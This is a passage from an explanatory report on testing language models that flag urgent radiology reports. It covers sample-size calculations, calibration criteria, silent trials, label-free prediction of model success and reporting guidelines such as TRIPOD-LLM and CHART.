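A margin of 5 percentage points requires a standard error of 0.05/1.96, or 0.0255. If the expected sensitivity is 90%, the test needs about 138 urgent reports. At 5% prevalence, that means about 2,770 reports in all, or a little over nine days' work at this hospital.

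Other aims need other numbers. The table assumes a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 95% and a prevalence of 5%.

| Aim | Cases that count | Reports in all |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity within 5 points | 73 non-urgent | 77 |
| Sensitivity within 5 points | 138 urgent | 2,770 |
| Positive predictive value (49%) within 5 points | 384 flagged | 4,150 |
| Good chance of showing that sensitivity exceeds 85% | 363 urgent | 7,260 |
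| Sensitivity for head scans alone (a fifth of urgent reports) within 5 points | 138 urgent head scans | 13,830 |

The fourth row matters most to this hospital, which has set a minimum sensitivity of 85%. If the true sensitivity is 90%, the model will find about 124 of 138 urgent reports, and the Wilson interval will run from 84% to 94%, which does not rule out a sensitivity below 85%. The whole interval would lie above 85% only if the model found at least 126, which would happen in about 35% of such tests. With 363 urgent reports, the chance that the whole interval lies above 85% rises to 80%. A team that plans only for a narrow interval may therefore be unable to show that a good model meets the minimum, even if the test is sound.

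Whittle and colleagues suggest that the whole 95% interval should be no more than 10 points wide, or a margin of 5 points. Their formula shares the usual interval's weakness near 100%. In their main example, with an expected sensitivity of 98.8%, it requires only 42 patients, of whom about 18 have the outcome. If a model found all 18, the Wilson interval would still run from 82% to 100%. They report that the Agresti–Coull interval also gives 42, but their own formula for that interval gives a width of more than 25 points with 42 patients.

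### Riley's criteria for predicted risks

If the hospital wants a probability rather than a yes or no, so that it can choose its own cutoff, the test also has to check the probabilities. The standard advice comes from a 2024 *BMJ* series on prediction models. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, set out the steps of an external validation, from finding a good dataset to judging clinical usefulness. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, explain how to choose the size of the dataset. They calculate how many patients are needed to estimate each of four measures precisely, and take the largest number.

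The observed/expected ratio is the number of outcomes that occurred divided by the number the model predicted. If φ is the prevalence and SE is the acceptable standard error of the ratio's logarithm, then

> N = (1 − φ) / (φ × SE²)

If 5% of reports are urgent, a standard error of 0.1 requires 1,900 reports. If the true ratio were 1, the interval would typically run from about 0.82 to 1.22.

The calibration slope measures how steeply the real risk rises as the predicted risk rises, with both on the log-odds scale. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. The third criterion concerns the AUROC.

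The fourth concerns net benefit, which subtracts the harm of false alarms from the gain of true ones:

> net benefit = true positives / N − (false positives / N) × t / (1 − t)

Here t is the probability at which staff would act. At 10%, as with the treatment threshold, one missed urgent report counts as much as nine false alarms. Among 1,000 reports, 50 of them urgent, a model with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% would on average find 45 urgent reports and raise 47.5 false alarms. Its net benefit equals that of finding about 40 urgent reports with no false alarms.

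Riley and colleagues calculate the sample size needed to validate a model that predicts which patients admitted with covid-19 will get worse, an outcome seen in 43% of them. The study would need 423 patients for the observed/expected ratio, 347 for the AUROC, at most 407 for net benefit and 949 for the calibration slope. Meeting all four requirements therefore takes 949 patients, of whom 408 would get worse. Under an older rule from Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, a study needs at least 100 patients with the outcome and ideally 200 or more, which here would mean only 233 or 466 patients in total.

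To show why sample size matters, researchers simulated 100 studies of 100 patients each, in which the model's probabilities were exactly right. Among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from about 0 to 30% across the studies. With 949 patients per study, the observed risk varied by only 5 to 15 percentage points over most of the range of predicted risks. Using 2,137 patients would reduce this variation to 5 to 10 points, but the researchers considered the larger sample hard to justify.

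A sample of 949 reports would be too small for the radiology example, because only about 47 of them would be urgent. The calculation for the slope also depends on how the predicted risks are distributed, and language models often give probabilities close to 0 or 1. Riley and colleagues suggest a pilot study when the distribution is unknown, and its patients can count towards the final sample. In a zero-shot test, these patients should count only if the team did not use them to write the prompt.

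These criteria apply to any model that gives each patient a probability. *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models* (2026) explains that the model's complexity is irrelevant because a validation study does not use patients' data to improve the model. But the paper assumes that a model always gives the same patient the same risk. A language model may not, so the team should fix its settings or average a set number of runs, then use the same procedure on the ward. If the hospital plans to recalibrate the probabilities, it should do so before the test, using separate reports.

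A model that only answers yes or no has no calibration slope, so the table of sensitivity and predictive values is the right guide. When a model gives probabilities, Whittle and colleagues want researchers to use the sample sizes for sensitivity and similar measures in addition to Riley's four criteria.

### Grading the reports and comparing clinicians

Two radiologists independently decide whether each report contains an urgent finding, without seeing the model's answers, and a third settles disagreements. At half a minute per report, the first two would spend about 46 hours in total on 2,770 reports.

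If the team graded only the flagged reports, it could not calculate sensitivity, because nobody would find the urgent reports that the model missed. To save time, the team could instead grade all 256 or so flagged reports and a random 500 of the others. This would remove nearly three quarters of the work, but the 500 would contain only about three of the model's 14 misses. Each of those three would represent five misses, so the margin of error for sensitivity would grow from 5 points to about 11.

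The team also needs to know how well people do on the same reports. The fairest comparison is with whoever would otherwise sort them, perhaps a junior doctor. Several doctors can divide the reports at random, so that none has to read all 2,770. They should see the same text as the model and should not know its answers. In the review by Suh and colleagues, only 11 (38%) of the 29 case-based radiology studies with human readers reported whether the readers were blinded.

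The test report should give an uncertainty interval for every score and separate results for important groups, such as head scans, night shifts and reports by trainees. The 138 urgent reports include only about 28 head scans, so separate results can reveal very poor performance in a group but cannot show that the model is equally safe across all groups. The team should also adjust for the number of comparisons it makes. In the same review, only 11 of the 49 case-based studies that compared three or more readers, counting models as readers, adjusted their P values for multiple comparisons.

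### A second hospital and a silent trial

The team then repeats the test at a second hospital with the model and prompt unchanged. If the score falls, the second hospital can adapt the prompt on a separate set of its own reports and test again, but it should publish both results. Readers can then see whether the original system transfers and what some local work can achieve.

Even a good result at two hospitals comes from stored reports. In a silent trial, the model runs on new patients as they arrive, but clinicians do not see its answers. *The silent trial* describes one such trial of a model that predicts whether a blockage is causing an infant's swollen kidney. The model's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, no better than guessing. The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the format of the images had changed. After they corrected these problems, the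 AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

Unlike that trained model, a zero-shot model would not have learned the typical ages of one hospital's patients, but a change of file format can disrupt either kind. In the radiology example, a silent trial could show that the software cuts off long reports, that radiologists often correct a report after signing it, or that the model takes 20 minutes to answer on busy mornings. Four weeks would also provide about 420 urgent reports, enough to recheck the 85% minimum.

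Two hospital studies show how this works, though neither tested a general-purpose language model. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (2026), a London children's hospital ran a trained model silently for six months on 1,052 admissions and calculated its performance for each month. Monthly results can show a gradual decline that a single average would hide. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026), a system looked for signs of lung cancer, but radiologists and clinicians did not see its results. Because the system could not affect care, the hospitals' governance teams could approve the work as a service evaluation.

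Methods for silent trials still vary a good deal. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) cites a review by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found mixed terminology and no formal guidance. A silent trial cannot show whether patients benefit, because nobody acts on the model's answers. Once the flags are in use, staff may ignore them, or radiologists may rely on them and telephone less often. Measuring those effects requires a trial in which some wards or shifts receive the flags and others do not.

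### Can a hospital foresee success without labels?

Labelling takes most of the work in this plan, so a hospital would save a great deal of effort if it could tell from the model's answers alone whether the test was worth running. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to do this, using 316 prediction tasks from 31 datasets covering medicine, finance, transport and social surveys. They turned each table row into text and asked four models, including GPT-4o, for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Thirty-one tasks used the dataset's usual outcome, and the other 285 used one of its other columns.

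GPT-4o-mini had a median AUROC of 0.72 on the main tasks, but it scored above 0.9 on some and did no better than guessing on others. Success on one task was a weak predictor of success on others in the same dataset. Differences between tasks within a dataset accounted for 81% of the variation in its AUROC, and differences between datasets for the other 19%. A hospital should therefore not assume a model that finds fractures in its reports will also find urgent bleeding.

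Ren and colleagues then compared several ways to predict the AUROC without labels:

- **Asking the model.** They described the task and asked the model to predict its own AUROC or rate its confidence. GPT-4o's answers had some relation to its results, but those of the three smaller models had none.
- **Testing related tasks.** They measured how well the model predicted other columns in the same dataset. This was a poor guide for all four models.
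- **Measuring the spread of the predicted risks.** They calculated the standard deviation of the model's probabilities. This was the best single measure for every model. It explained about 60% of the variation in GPT-4o's AUROC across the main tasks and 27% of the variation in that of a small Llama model.

The spread of a model's predicted probabilities is useful because a model that cannot do a task often predicts the same risk for nearly everyone. GPT-4o-mini's average AUROC was 0.84 on tasks where its probabilities had a standard deviation of at least 0.4, compared with 0.72 overall.

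The hospital could not use that cutoff for urgent reports, because the standard deviation depends on prevalence. A perfect model that gave 100% to the 5% of reports that are urgent and 0% to the rest would have a standard deviation of only √(0.05 × 0.95), or 0.22. A useless model that gave 100% to a random half of the reports and 0% to the other half would have a standard deviation of 0.5. The hospital can still use the standard deviation to detect a model that gives almost every report the same probability, but a wide spread is not evidence that the model is right.

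Ren and colleagues recommend their measures for deciding which tasks to try first, but call for validation on labelled data before any high-stakes use. Some tasks with a wide spread had poor results, and even tasks with a good AUROC often had probabilities that were consistently too high or too low, which nobody can detect without knowing the outcomes. The datasets were also public, so the models' training data may have included similar data. The study used one style of prompt and models from 2023 and 2024.

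### Reporting guidelines and what authors report

Another hospital can judge whether a result applies to its own patients only if it knows how the first team got it. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, provide a checklist of 19 main items and 50 subitems, of which 14 and 32 apply to every study. For the radiology test, the most important requirements are these:

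- **Model.** Authors give its name, version and last training date, the settings, and, for a proprietary model, the date on which they ran it.
- **Prompt.** They describe how they designed and selected it, and which data they used to do so.
- **Test data.** They give the source, the dates of the oldest and newest text, the treatment of missing data, and the number of patients and outcomes.
- **Labels.** They say how many people labelled the cases, what experience those people had and how often they agreed.

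The requirement to name the data used to develop the prompt is especially useful because it shows whether a team tuned its prompt on the test cases. The checklist has no item on why the team chose its sample size, although the original TRIPOD guideline for prediction models has one.

*Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) presents CHART, a checklist of 12 items and 39 subitems that does cover the choice of sample size. Authors must also publish their prompts and all the chatbot's answers, give the date and place of each query, and say whether they started a new chat for each question and whether the graders knew which chatbot had answered. CHART applies to studies in which a chatbot gives health advice or summarises evidence, so TRIPOD-LLM fits the radiology test better. Both groups plan to update their checklists as the technology changes.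 An expert panel for TRIPOD-LLM is due to meet every three months, and the CHART group plans to review its update schedule by the end of 2026.

Neither checklist measures quality. A team could report every item and still have tested 30 hand-picked vignettes.

Publishing a checklist does not seem to change practice quickly. Suh and colleagues compared radiology studies published before the TRIPOD-LLM checklist came out on 25 July 2024 with those published from that date to the end of the year.

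| What the study reported | Before (124 studies) | After (122 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | 27% | 29% |
| Date of access | 37% | 34% |
| Full prompts | 52% | 30% |
| Number of attempts per question | 27% | 18% |

Only the fall in the reporting of full prompts was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. It fell partly because more authors gave examples of their prompts instead of the full text. This is a weak test of the checklist, because authors had probably written most of the later papers before it existed. More recent evidence is not much better. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* (2026) found that none of eight studies gave its prompts in full and only one mentioned a reporting guideline. A 2025 review of 23 kidney studies, *Clinical applications and limitations of large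 language models in nephrology*, also found that authors often left out details of the model and the prompt.

At a natural prevalence of 5%, a test set of 134 reports, the median size in the radiology review, would include only about seven urgent ones, compared with the 138 in the plan. None of the 71 case-based studies (65.1% of 109) that used public cases had reworded them. The share of studies with hospital data rose from 18% to 33% after July 2024, but the increase could be due to chance (P = .08).

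### What 30 cases are good for

A test of 30 cases is still worth doing, because it takes little effort and can save the hospital from labelling thousands of reports for a model that would fail. Suppose the radiology team first tests the model on 30 urgent reports from the hospital's own records and plans to stop if it misses seven or more. The table shows how often the team would stop.

| True sensitivity | Chance of missing at least 7 of 30 |
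|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 80% | 39% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 60% | 98% |

The rule almost never rejects a model that is good enough and nearly always rejects a terrible one. But a model with a sensitivity of 80%, which is below the hospital's minimum, would pass 61% of the time. The small test can therefore justify stopping or going on to the full test, but not using the model.

Small tests are also useful for finding kinds of error. If the model misreads "no evidence of bleeding" as bleeding in one report out of ten, a test with 30 reports that contain such a phrase has a 96% chance of showing the error at least once. A single example shows that the error exists, so the team can change the prompt before the full test. If the error affects only one such report in 100, the chance of seeing it falls to 26%, so its absence from 30 reports is little evidence that the model doesn't make it.

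A small study can also help researchers plan a large one. In another example from Riley and colleagues, researchers used a sample of 53 people to test a model that predicts back pain from brain scans and other measurements. The model explained 40% of the variation in pain, with an interval from 20% to 60%. This estimate was too imprecise to judge the model, but it was enough to calculate that the next study should include at least 886 people.

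For rare diseases, a larger sample may not exist. A hospital that sees four patients a year with a disease would need more than seven years to collect 30. In that case the team should test the model on every patient it has, report the wide interval and publish the result for each case, with identifying details removed. If ten hospitals each test 30 patients under the same protocol and publish whatever they find, their combined results will cover 300 patients and show how much the model's accuracy varies between hospitals.
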